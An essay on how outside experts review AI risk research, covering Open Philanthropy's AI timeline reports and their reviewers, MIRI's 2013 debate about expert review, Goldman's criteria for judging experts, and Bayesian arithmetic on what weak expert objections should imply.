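# Criteria for external expert review of AI risk research

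## What external review of AI risk research is and why it is hard to arrange

External review of AI risk research means having research on the dangers of advanced AI judged by people who neither wrote it nor work for the organisation that produced it. This research ranges from philosophical arguments that future systems might escape human control to measurements of what present models can do. Donors, officials and ordinary readers often have to act on it without being able to check it. Asking experts is the natural remedy, but someone has to choose the experts and decide what to conclude from their answers.

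Funding can depend on the result of a review, though people in the field disagree about how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI risk organisation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he recalls staff of Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, telling him that two of its reports represented the worldview that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. A commenter who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the beliefs in those reports made little difference to grants for technical research.

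### What reviewers read and what they are asked

Some AI risk research consists of arguments and forecasts, such as Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity. Its reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and superforecasters (people chosen for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). A reviewer of such a report can inspect its premises and probabilities but has no experiment to repeat. Technical papers are closer to ordinary science, since a reviewer can check a proof or rerun the code. In a risk report, an AI company argues for its own estimate of the danger its models pose, and much of the evidence may be held inside the company.

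A reviewer of any document may face three separate questions: whether it is correct, whether it bears on the risk, and whether the organisation behind it is worth supporting. A theorem can be flawless but irrelevant to any system that anyone will build, and a mathematician may be able to vouch for the proof without having an opinion about its use. An organisation can publish a weak paper and still deserve a grant because nobody else is working on the problem. When Open Philanthropy asked outside academics to read MIRI's papers in 2016, it was deciding on a grant, and it could not make that decision solely from reports on the quality of the proofs.

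### Why journal peer review does not carry over

In ordinary peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to specialists, usually at least two and usually anonymous, and can reject it if they judge it inadequate. *Doing EA Better*, an essay that about ten members of the effective altruism (EA) movement published anonymously in 2023, called for this or something equivalent. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and they fund much of the research on AI risk. The essay complained that blog posts by prominent members had become accepted wisdom without being checked by "domain-experts external to the EA community". The complaint is fair, but this field lacks much of what peer review depends on.

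The main claims in AI risk research concern events that have not happened. A referee for a forecast that machines will outperform scientists has only trends, analogies and judgement to go on, whereas a referee for a drug trial can check whether the data support the conclusion. The outcome may come decades after the review.

No single discipline covers the subject, either. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, listed the questions involved in forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and matched each to one or more fields. Comparing AI models with brains requires neuroscience. Asking whether the economy could suddenly grow much faster requires growth economics and economic history, and forecasting from minimal information is a problem in philosophy and probability. Karnofsky concluded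 that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. He also doubted that the question suits a university department, because it is more like predicting who will win an election than like political science.

Much of the work appears outside journals. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed papers and states that this leaves out a significant part of the field, including discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites central to parts of it. Officials also often see AI research before peer review is complete. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the comments that the public and organisations send to regulators, found that preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later reached a peer-reviewed venue. These figures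 cover all kinds of AI research, not just risk research, and do not measure its quality.

A new journal may close part of the gap. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, explained in *An alignment journal coming soon* that existing venues lack suitable reviewers for some kinds of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of this research deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference because it doesn't improve a score on a standard benchmark. The journal plans to pay its reviewers, and for each accepted paper a reviewer will write a public summary of its strengths and caveats. One aim stated in *An alignment journal features and policies* is to help funders and researchers in neighbouring fields understand the best results.

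By the late summer of 2026 the editors were inviting selected papers. Their announcement, *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, requires papers to be both correct and valuable to other researchers. The editors also ask for claims that would still matter if any particular model were deleted, which nearly rules out a company's report on its own model. Governance is outside the scope for now, and the list of welcome topics does not mention forecasts of when AI will arrive. Anyone who wants those reviewed must still arrange it privately.

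The last obstacle is that few people outside this research know it well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew certain terms. About 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics, had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. For "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly, the figure was 58%.

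Respondents who knew the literature better also tended to be more worried about the risk. Asked to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. A funder who requires reviewers to know the literature will therefore draw mostly on people who already take the danger seriously. To get uncommitted reviewers, the funder will have to pay them to learn the literature first. These numbers are rough, because only a tenth of the people Field approached replied, and about ten at most were safety researchers, the majority from a single fellowship. This kind of survey also can't show whether reading about the risk makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

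### Open Philanthropy's forecasting reports

No single discipline covers the question of when transformative AI might arrive, so Open Philanthropy's researchers wrote separate reports on different aspects of it, and the foundation looked for a different kind of expert to review each one. Karnofsky listed who had reviewed each report and acknowledged that two had not been reviewed.

| Report | Question | Reviewers |
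|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | When will someone be able to afford the computation to train a transformative system? | Machine learning researchers |
| Brain Computation | How much computation matches a human brain? | Neuroscientists and others, in over 20 conversations; no published reviews |
| Explosive Growth | Could the world economy grow by more than 30% a year before 2100? | Economists |
| Semi-informative Priors | What should one expect, knowing only how long and how hard people have tried? | Academics who work on probability and uncertainty |
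| Human Trajectory | Where does the long-run path of economic growth lead? | None, though Explosive Growth reuses much of the analysis |
| Past AI Forecasts | Did earlier predictions about AI promise too much? | None |

The commenter who answered Yudkowsky said a typical investigation took more than a year, with expert review as a long final stage before publication. Karnofsky reported that some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, but that no report seemed to contradict a clear expert consensus. This is the foundation's own reading of reviews it commissioned, although readers can look up most of them.

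When each expert reviews only the part they know, the step that combines the parts can go unreviewed. An economist can assess the growth model but not the neuroscience, and none of these reviewers was assigned the step from the separate reports to Karnofsky's overall estimate, which was a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Two volunteers, Simon and Vasco, later examined that step in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022). They fitted probability curves to three of the underlying forecasts and got between 11% and 42% for 2060. They still thought 50% was reasonable, partly because their curves were least reliable for the years in the middle.

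Most of the argument about reviewers has concerned Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. Cotra used quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation is needed to train a transformative AI system. She then projected when falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would make that training affordable, with a median date of around 2050.

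Simon and Vasco listed seven reviewers, one of them anonymous. Roger Grosse was an assistant professor at Toronto and Julian Michael was a doctoral student. Rohin Shah worked on DeepMind's safety team, Sam Bowman was visiting the AI company Anthropic, Marius Hobbhahn had a grant for independent safety research, and Jennifer Lin was at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of existential risk. Lin dates her review, *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, to April 2022, so it cannot have been among those Karnofsky cited in 2021. Open Philanthropy later added *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* to the public folder, but this was not an external review, because David Roodman was a colleague who had written the Human Trajectory report for Open Philanthropy.

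One critic inside the effective altruism movement asked why such a wealthy foundation had not made more use of eminent scientists, and suggested Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the best-known AI researcher, and the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. The critic wanted such people to lead the research, not just review it. Defenders replied that Hinton usually declined at the time to predict more than five years ahead, and that someone can be brilliant at designing neural networks and poor at forecasting them. Karnofsky had already compared relying on AI researchers alone with asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know some of what matters but forecasting is a different activity. Another defence was that specialists with no interest in the question would misread the report, so the foundation was right to choose people who had already engaged with the argument.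 That may be true, but people often engage with an argument because they already find it plausible.

Later data has clarified the dispute over the forecast a little. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged the median about twenty years too late and traced most of the error to one number. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data put the figure near 200%. She had said that this was the part she had researched least. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data than Cotra, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster, and a pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, had remarked in passing that the evidence for her figure was thin. Lin argued instead that the designs of 2022 might never scale up to general intelligence, which would make the date later. A reader who replied to Lin thought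 the disagreement was a matter of intuition, since Lin seemed to give that possibility a 50% chance, Cotra 10%, and the reader at most 5%.

Neither of the people who identified the weak number was an eminent scientist. That is some evidence against the idea that the panel needed eminent scientists, though it is a single case and nobody knows what Hinton would have written.

### Insiders, outsiders and the weight of a verdict

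Simon and Vasco called the reviewers credible based on their posts and affiliations, and said they had not analysed the reviews. In this they were outsiders. An outsider cannot judge a reviewer's reasons, or has not tried to, and must rely on signs such as credentials, interests and track record. An insider knows the research well enough to judge the reasons directly. The same person can be both, as when an economist is an insider on the report on growth but an outsider on the one on brains. Philosophers have studied the outsider's position for some time. In *Experts*, for example, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe.

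Either kind of reader needs some way to say how much a verdict should move them. The likelihood ratio does this. It is the probability of the verdict if the work is sound, divided by the probability of the same verdict if the work is unsound. ("Sound", for a forecast, has to mean that the reasoning and inputs hold up, since a careful forecast can still miss.) Bayes' rule gives the probability that the work is sound, once the verdict is in:

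P(sound | verdict) = P(verdict | sound) × P(sound) / P(verdict)

The same formula holds with "unsound" in place of "sound". Dividing one by the other cancels P(verdict), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Suppose a donor thinks a report is as likely to be sound as not, and hires a reviewer who approves 80% of sound reports and 40% of unsound ones. Out of 100 such reports, the reviewer would approve 40 of the 50 sound ones and 20 of the 50 unsound ones. Since 40 of the 60 approved reports are sound, approval raises the probability that the donor's report is sound from 50% to about 67%. Equivalently, approval has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

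If this reviewer rejects the report, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, and the donor's confidence that the report is sound drops to 25%. Rejection changes the donor's confidence more than approval does because this reviewer is fairly generous. If a reviewer approved 80% of reports whether or not they were sound, the ratio would be 1 and the donor would stay at 50% whatever the verdict. If a more sceptical donor began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the first reviewer's approval would raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The two donors would still disagree about how likely the report is to be sound, but they can agree that the approval doubled the odds.

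The calculation takes the 80% and the 40% as given, but in practice someone has to estimate them. We could estimate a weather forecaster's accuracy by counting past successes and failures, but events have so far tested very little AI risk research. An insider can partly make up for this by reading the review and checking whether its objections hold, while an outsider has to guess both figures from what they can see about the reviewer.

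## What a review can tell insiders and what it can tell outsiders

An August 2013 exchange on LessWrong concerned this difference between readers. It took place under *Follow up to Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes*, which urged donors to gather more information about uncertain causes before committing to them. A reader asked for the most cost-effective way to become more certain about MIRI's impact, and one answer was more review by outside experts. A MIRI representative, apparently Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, agreed but wanted experts who had shown they could change their minds and who would work through the arguments. Someone objected that this sounded like a way to blame any unwelcome result on the choice of experts.

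The representative answered that MIRI wanted to learn from a review whether its basic assumptions, and the strategy that seemed to follow from them, were sound, while outsiders wanted to learn whether MIRI was "a reasonable thing to support and emulate". Because the two groups knew very different amounts about AI risk, they ought to respond to the same review differently. The representative gave two examples, neither of which was a commissioned review.

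### Kelly's reassurance and Christiano's critique

In the EconTalk podcast episode *Kelly on Technology and What Technology Wants* (November 2010), the economist Russ Roberts interviewed Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mainly about Kelly's new book. They ended by discussing the possibility that technology will make an enormous leap in self-organisation. According to the MIRI representative, Kelly's reasoning apparently eased some of Roberts's worry about AI.

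Part of that reasoning involved the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. The representative saw at once that this had no bearing on whether to worry, but did not explain why. One reason is that the thesis doesn't address speed or cost. A machine could be dangerous by doing what brains already do, but faster or in a million copies.

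Roberts may not have known enough about computation to see this. He had also interviewed Robin Hanson, an economist who takes the prospect of a sudden, robot-driven transformation of society seriously. In *Roberts On Robots*, Hanson quotes Roberts as saying that Hanson made it "actually sound plausible". The representative imagined Roberts stuck between two people with fairly good credentials in long-term technology forecasting, one telling him to worry and the other telling him not to. MIRI, meanwhile, had learned nothing that gave it reason to re-examine its assumptions.

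The other example concerned hard takeoff, the idea that an AI could very quickly improve itself from modest ability to far beyond human level. In mid-2012 Paul Christiano, who had just finished an undergraduate degree, criticised Yudkowsky's standard argument for high confidence in a hard takeoff, with help from another researcher, Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky and the representative had considered the speed of takeoff a "moderately closed question". Afterwards they treated it as open, and Yudkowsky wrote a paper about it, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The representative doubted that Christiano could have influenced outsiders much, because his credentials were much weaker than Kelly's or Hanson's.

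The argument behind these examples is that insiders judge a review by its reasoning, while outsiders judge it by the reviewer's standing. A review can have one without the other, so it can inform one group but not the other.

Insiders and outsiders have evidence with different likelihood ratios. Roberts learned that someone like Kelly was not worried, which could easily happen whether or not AI was dangerous. MIRI had Christiano's objections, and objections that good would have been hard to produce if the case for confidence had no flaws.

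Nobody is likely to dispute that a reviewer's standing can be a poor guide to the quality of their reasons. It is less clear that insiders judge those reasons well, or that outsiders have only the reviewer's standing to judge by.

### Insiders judging objections to their own work

MIRI itself decided that Kelly's point was irrelevant and that Christiano's was good. Its staff knew the subject, but their work also depended on AI being dangerous. Knowledge may not protect people much from this kind of pressure. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a reason to have someone else check when a theorem's critics have a stake in the answer, though it doesn't mean that novices are as good as experts at spotting an irrelevant theorem.

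Christiano's case shows that MIRI could concede a point, but the concession did little to threaten its work or funding. If the speed of takeoff is an open question, an institute like MIRI has more to study, and nothing in Christiano's critique implied that donors should stop paying for the work. The concession was also limited. In a later discussion, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a comment from MIRI's side warned readers not to take its lack of a substantive reply as agreement with Christiano.

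Insiders with a stake are sometimes right. Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told the MIRI representative that he didn't think much about AI risk because he was fairly confident that AI was hundreds of years away. The representative disagreed but had not had time to go through the reasons with him. By 2026 Norvig's forecast looked far too long, but an outsider who went by credentials in 2013 would have sided with him.

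An insider can come from outside the organisation under review. A computer scientist with no connection to MIRI could have told Roberts whether the Church-Turing thesis mattered. MIRI acknowledged the value of such people in its 2024 communications strategy, where it described discussions with very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial" because only those audiences can hold it to a high standard.

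### What outsiders can learn without judging the reasons

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that outsiders can use to compare experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to rate them, including formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

An outsider can sometimes see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. More often the justification is indirect. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the outsider can infer that the first probably knows more. Roberts could not make this comparison while talking to Kelly, because nobody was there to answer Kelly.

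As an economist, though, Roberts could judge some of what Kelly said with little help. Kelly apparently also argued that there is almost no reason to build human-like intelligence when people can make it so easily in nine months. A participant in the 2013 exchange replied that a worker takes more than twenty years to produce and that human labour is still costly and limited in supply.

Outsiders could not follow Christiano's critique. He made it in conversations and whiteboard calculations that left only scattered notes, and when someone in the thread asked whether it was public, they were told it was not. This weakens the example, because outsiders lacked his reasons as well as any grounds for trusting him. If a famous professor had made the critique in the same way, outsiders would have had only the professor's reputation to judge it by.

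Agreement from other experts gave Roberts little help, since Hanson and Kelly disagreed. Goldman adds that extra experts count for nothing if they merely repeat one another. Christiano had stronger support because the people he was criticising partly conceded. An outsider could reason, without following the calculations, that Yudkowsky was unlikely to give up a confident position to a recent graduate unless the objections were good. This evidence is weakened by the fact that it comes from MIRI, which might want to appear open-minded.

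Kelly had the stronger credentials, though they were in writing and editing, not computer science. Credentials can also come from an interested party. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) lists Hanson's posts at George Mason University and Oxford on its title page, and describes Yudkowsky there as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". MIRI, which published the book, employed Yudkowsky.

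Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect conclusions. In that study, 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Kelly was selling a book in which he argued that the benefits of technology slightly outweigh its costs, so he had an interest in being reassuring. But he also told Roberts that earlier technologies had caused most of today's problems, and that no technology is really powerful unless people can powerfully abuse it. Roberts praised him for not being a salesman. Christiano had no book to promote, but he was close enough to MIRI to argue with its staff in person, which an outsider could take as a sign of either knowledge or partiality.

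Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later be one anybody can check. For example, few people can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Kelly had a track record of sorts. He claimed that technologies almost never die out, and had found that every farm implement on one page of a century-old mail-order catalogue was still in production. By Kelly's account, the radio journalist Robert Krulwich didn't believe this and had two people spend a month checking the whole catalogue, and they found no exceptions. This suggests that Kelly checks his claims, but farm tools are very different from AI. Christiano had no track record in 2012 that an outsider could look up.

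In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that such evidence can do what Goldman wants, arguing that an outsider needs expertise to apply the criteria in a serious dispute. Skilled debaters can look better informed than real experts. Both sides can point to credentials and accuse each other of bias, and they may disagree about which past successes are relevant. In Levy's view, people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, readers who trusted MIRI would take its concession to Christiano as honest, while others might call it publicity.

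Levy's main examples are disputes, such as that over climate change, in which one side has deliberately imitated the signs of expertise. Nobody did that in Roberts's studio, where a cautious outsider could still learn a little.

Extending trust from one group to another can also be useful. A comment in the 2013 thread pointed out that GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was clearly not an ally of MIRI, had looked into climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war and reached the same conclusions as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and like-minded others, including MIRI. Donors who relied on GiveWell could therefore trust that group's judgement about catastrophes somewhat more. They could not trust it much more about AI, because AI was not among the four risks and GiveWell called its investigations shallow.

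### When it is reasonable not to be moved

The MIRI representative expected outsiders to ignore even Christiano's reasons, and thought this fairly appropriate, calling it "epistemic learned helplessness". The phrase comes from Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which describes how he read unorthodox theories of ancient history and found each one practically proven. Different books traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. These theories could not all be right, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years becoming an expert, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology even if he could not answer the other side.

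Bayes' rule shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a reader is convinced by the arguments for 90% of true claims in some field and 80% of false ones. For this reader, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1. If the reader thought a claim 5% likely before hearing the argument, being convinced should raise that to only about 5.6%. A specialist who is convinced by the arguments for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones has a ratio of 9, and should go from 5% to about 32% if convinced by the same argument. The first reader can stay near 5% without finding a flaw in the argument, as long as they know that they usually find bad arguments in this field convincing too.

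Readers therefore need some sign that their own judgement in the field is poor. Alexander had one, because theories that contradicted each other had all persuaded him. Roberts had a similar sign if both Hanson and Kelly swayed him. It also helps to have someone better to defer to, which is harder in AI risk than in archaeology because, as Karnofsky observed of AI timelines, no profession specialises in the question. A reader with nobody to defer to can only stay near their starting opinion, which doesn't mean concluding that there is no danger. The same caution applies to rebuttals, because a reader who can't judge MIRI's case for worrying can't judge Kelly's case against it either.

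Someone has to find out whether an argument is right, so not everyone should ignore it. In a later essay, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander complains that many writers mocked people for believing in lost civilisations but never explained the giant underwater pyramids that had impressed those people. It eventually helped him to learn enough geology to understand how natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial. He would not have had to work this out himself if an expert had published that explanation.

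### Making one review useful to both

One participant in the 2013 exchange wanted to hear what independent AI experts thought of MIRI's assumptions, perhaps with MIRI's detailed explanation of why the experts were wrong. Insiders would learn the experts' reasons, and outsiders could see how each side answered the other's points. The MIRI representative expected such exchanges to become easier the following year, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would set out the basic claims in one place.

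Publication also lets other people vouch for a reviewer who has no standing. If Christiano had written up his critique in 2012, a well-known computer scientist could have read and endorsed it, and outsiders could have relied on that endorsement without following the argument.

Outsiders also need to see replies, and those can be slow. Christiano published an essay on takeoff speeds in 2018. Someone on MIRI's side attributed its lack of a reply to competing priorities and the number of separate points its views involved. Meanwhile, anyone following Goldman's advice to notice which points go unanswered would have counted the silence in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky responded at length in September 2021, in one of a series of discussions that MIRI published. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), the series' closing thread, Christiano, Yudkowsky and three other participants offered to take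 readers' questions. Outsiders would not have had to guess for three years if MIRI had published a short reply in 2018 stating which of Christiano's premises it rejected.

Predictions can help people who will never read the arguments, if the wording is precise. Christiano's essay defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone with economic statistics could check whether this had happened.

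People can still argue afterwards about what a vaguer claim predicted. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a commenter said that in about 2018 they had thought it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. They said that deferring to MIRI's writing, as they understood it, would have led them to make bad predictions, but added that people now say MIRI's model had merely not ruled out that scenario.

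Christiano's test has its own drawback. Its result depends on the world economy and may not be known until long after a donor has had to decide. A reviewer who wants to help that donor could add a few predictions that can be checked within a year or two.

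## Whether weak objections from experts support the work they reject

Kelly's remark about the Church-Turing thesis was a poor reason not to worry about AI. In the 2013 exchange, the MIRI representative then asked what MIRI should conclude if far better qualified critics, after far more work, also had only poor reasons. The representative imagined ten of the world's top AI experts spending two weeks with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, trying to understand the case for AI risk. The experts conclude that AI isn't much of a risk, but offer only two main objections, even when pressed for more. The representative said this should make both institutes more confident that they were on the right track, but meant the scenario as an illustration and didn't expect it to happen.

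One of the two objections is the Chinese room argument. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The other is a denial of causal functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. Both objections concern whether a machine could really have a mind, but the case for risk depends on what a machine could do. The person in Searle's room gives good answers without understanding Chinese, and a system that understood nothing might likewise carry out a plan that killed people.

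### What a failed search for flaws is worth

Capable people who search hard for a flaw will probably find one if it is there. But they may miss it, and even if the case is sound, they may raise an objection that looks strong because the answer to it is hard to see. Suppose the probability that the ten experts raise only weak objections is 0.6 if the case is sound and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so someone who thought the case 50% likely to be sound should go up to 75%, and someone who began at 10% should go up to 25%.

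The 0.2 is plausible only if the experts' chances of spotting the flaw are independent of one another. If each had a 15% chance, all ten would then miss it about 20% of the time (0.85 to the tenth power). If they all had the same training and tended to notice the same things, the group might do little better than one member, who would miss it 85% of the time.

Hasty dismissals are much weaker evidence for the work they reject. The representative added that MIRI gained no confidence from the bad arguments of people like Kelly, who seemed to be offering the first rejection that occurred to them. They would do that whether MIRI was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

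Silence from experts is even harder to interpret than weak objections. A post on Econlib, an economics website, argued that failing to argue is on average an admission of intellectual defeat, which would make a shortage of expert critics evidence in MIRI's favour. But as a LessWrong commenter observed, good critics usually have better things to do than refute a fringe position, so they will be scarce whether or not the position is true. Paying ten experts for two weeks' work would remove that explanation for their silence.

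The critics also need to be able to find a flaw if there is one. Another LessWrong commenter thought that an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers and its follow-up were very strong evidence that analytic philosophers had no compelling objection to the prediction of an intelligence explosion. Even if that is true, philosophers could easily miss an engineering mistake, and the prediction is largely about engineering.

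Philosophers of physics have studied a similar inference. Physicists sometimes support a theory they cannot yet test by pointing out that nobody has found an alternative. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) treats this as possible evidence, since there may be no alternative to find, but notes that scientists may instead not have been diligent or clever enough to find one. It proposes adding an argument from track record. If similar theories in the past usually turned out to be right, the searches for alternatives were probably good enough. MIRI would likewise need some reason to think that its experts usually find the flaws in arguments like this one, which is hard to get because events have settled so few of those arguments.

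### The experts still rejected the case

The ratio of 3 applies to finding that the experts have only weak objections. In the thought experiment they also reject the case, which is evidence too. If the case were sound and they found little wrong with it, we would expect many of them to accept it. The figures below split the 0.6 and the 0.2 according to whether the experts accept or reject the case.

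| Result of the two weeks | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak objections, experts accept the case | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Only weak objections, experts reject the case | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| Strong objections | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

On these figures the representative is still right, but the rejection raises confidence only from 50% to 57%. If the 0.20 were 0.10, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.67 and MIRI should become less confident. Whether weak objections support the work therefore depends on why experts reject arguments they cannot fault.

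Experts who give weak objections may be prejudiced, or they may know something they have not put into words. The blog post *bad arguments as evidence* describes a hypothetical world in which God exists and people often see him, but don't say so because they expect ridicule. Instead they ask how eyes could have evolved. A listener who has never seen God hears only the bad arguments and misses the evidence that led people to make them. Similarly, AI researchers might have learned from years of building systems that grand predictions about them usually fail, and mention the Chinese room only because someone asked them for a reason. The representative's condition that the hosts try hard to draw out other objections is meant to deal with this, but people often can't explain what experience has taught them.

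Weak reasons count against the view they are meant to support. *Updating on Bad Arguments* rejects the common idea that a bad argument should leave a listener's beliefs unchanged. Its example is someone who gives a 10% chance that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent, and whose friend disagrees. If the listener thought the friend might well have a good argument and then hears a bad one, the listener has reason to move away from the friend's view. Similarly, MIRI should become less confident when it learns that ten experts disagree, then more confident when it learns that their reasons are poor. Whether it ends up more confident than it began depends on which change is larger.

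### Who decides that an objection is weak

This assumes that the objections are weak. One participant in the exchange asked readers to state whose opinion that was. The "top 10 AI experts" are the people MIRI believes to be the top ten, and their primary reasons are what MIRI believes their reasons to be. The participant said that becoming more confident sounds a lot sillier when described this way, especially if MIRI has no more objective way to show that it knows better.

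This objection can go into the calculation. All MIRI observes is that it finds the objections weak, which will also happen when it wrongly dismisses a strong-looking one. Call the probability of that mistake e, and suppose it is the same whether or not the case is sound. To keep things simple, leave aside the experts' final decision and go back to 0.6 and 0.2. If the case is sound, the experts raise a strong-looking objection with probability 0.4, so MIRI finds only weak ones with probability 0.6 + 0.4e. If the case is unsound, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8e. The likelihood ratio is

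(0.6 + 0.4e) / (0.2 + 0.8e)

| e | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Likelihood ratio | A confidence of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 2.29 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The ratio falls quickly at first because an unsound case attracts twice as many strong objections as a sound one, which gives MIRI twice as many chances to dismiss one. At e = 0.5, most of the evidence is gone. If MIRI honestly thinks its e is close to zero, and a donor who has watched other organisations respond to critics puts it at 0.5, they will draw different conclusions from the same two weeks.

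A concession from MIRI is equally strong evidence against the case for any e below 1. MIRI admits to a strong objection with probability 0.4(1 − e) if the case is sound and 0.8(1 − e) if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is always one half. As long as authors don't also concede to weak objections to look open-minded, readers can learn more from what they concede than from what they dismiss.

The Chinese room argument is easy to classify as a weak objection, because many people with no stake in MIRI would agree that it misses the point. Another participant expected that if ten leading experts published such unconvincing reasons, many casual observers would also become more confident in MIRI's case. Norvig's belief that AI was hundreds of years away was much harder to classify in 2013, because MIRI could not have proved it wrong.

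Somebody who didn't write the disputed work should judge objections like Norvig's. A reader of *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a LessWrong post from July 2013, suggested having someone who is unconvinced by the original argument go through it, the rebuttal, the reply to the rebuttal and so on. They would judge only whether each rebuttal works, whatever they think of the conclusion. A sceptic might admit that the Chinese room is irrelevant without having to say that AI is dangerous. Sceptics can still make mistakes, but their mistakes are less likely to favour MIRI.

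### Blaming the choice of experts

Authors can also accept that an objection looks strong but dismiss the person who made it. The representative used the thought experiment in answering someone who worried that MIRI would respond to a review it disliked by saying that it had "picked the wrong AI experts".

The complaint about the experts may be true. The participant who expected casual observers to be persuaded also thought that ten experts whose best objection was the Chinese room argument would have to be a very unrepresentative sample. If hasty critics are as likely to object to sound work as to unsound work (a likelihood ratio of 1), MIRI is right to ask for careful ones.

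*Is my view contrarian?* expects the long-term impact of advanced AI to be extremely bad, but a survey of the 100 most cited authors in AI suggested that they were less pessimistic. The paper questions whether they were the relevant experts, since they knew current methods but had usually read little about long-term effects. A critic could call this an excuse, but the paper raises similar doubts about the people who did study long-term effects, who had no standard credential and no special record of accurate prediction. Rather than declare its own side the experts, it recommends remaining very uncertain in such cases about how far a view departs from expert opinion.

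The representative had linked the thought experiment to an essay by Robin Hanson, *Contrarian Excuses*, which Hanson wrote after an argument with Yudkowsky. Hanson starts from the claim that unorthodox views are on average less accurate than standard ones. People who hold them should therefore expect neutral outsiders to doubt them, and should point to some sign, visible from outside, that their group is more likely than most to be right. Hanson complains that they usually prefer one of four excuses:

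- people laughed at Galileo too;
- the standard experts are biased;
- the group has written far more detail than its critics;
- few people who study the group's work disagree with it.

Hanson thinks the first shows only that unorthodox views are sometimes right. The second leaves out the biases of the unorthodox, which are at least as easy to list. The third favors quantity, and supporters nearly always write more about their own theory than critics do.

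The fourth is closest to MIRI's request for experts who would study its arguments. Critics have less patience than supporters for reading a theory they doubt, so most who finish will be supporters. If many critics finish and still disagree, the group can write more and complain that the critics haven't read the new material, or decide that they know too little mathematics or sociology. Hanson observes that there is usually some definition of a valid critic that leaves the critics outnumbered. A reader of the essay added a newer version, in which people say that the "inferential distance" is too large, meaning that the listener lacks too many intermediate ideas to follow the argument.

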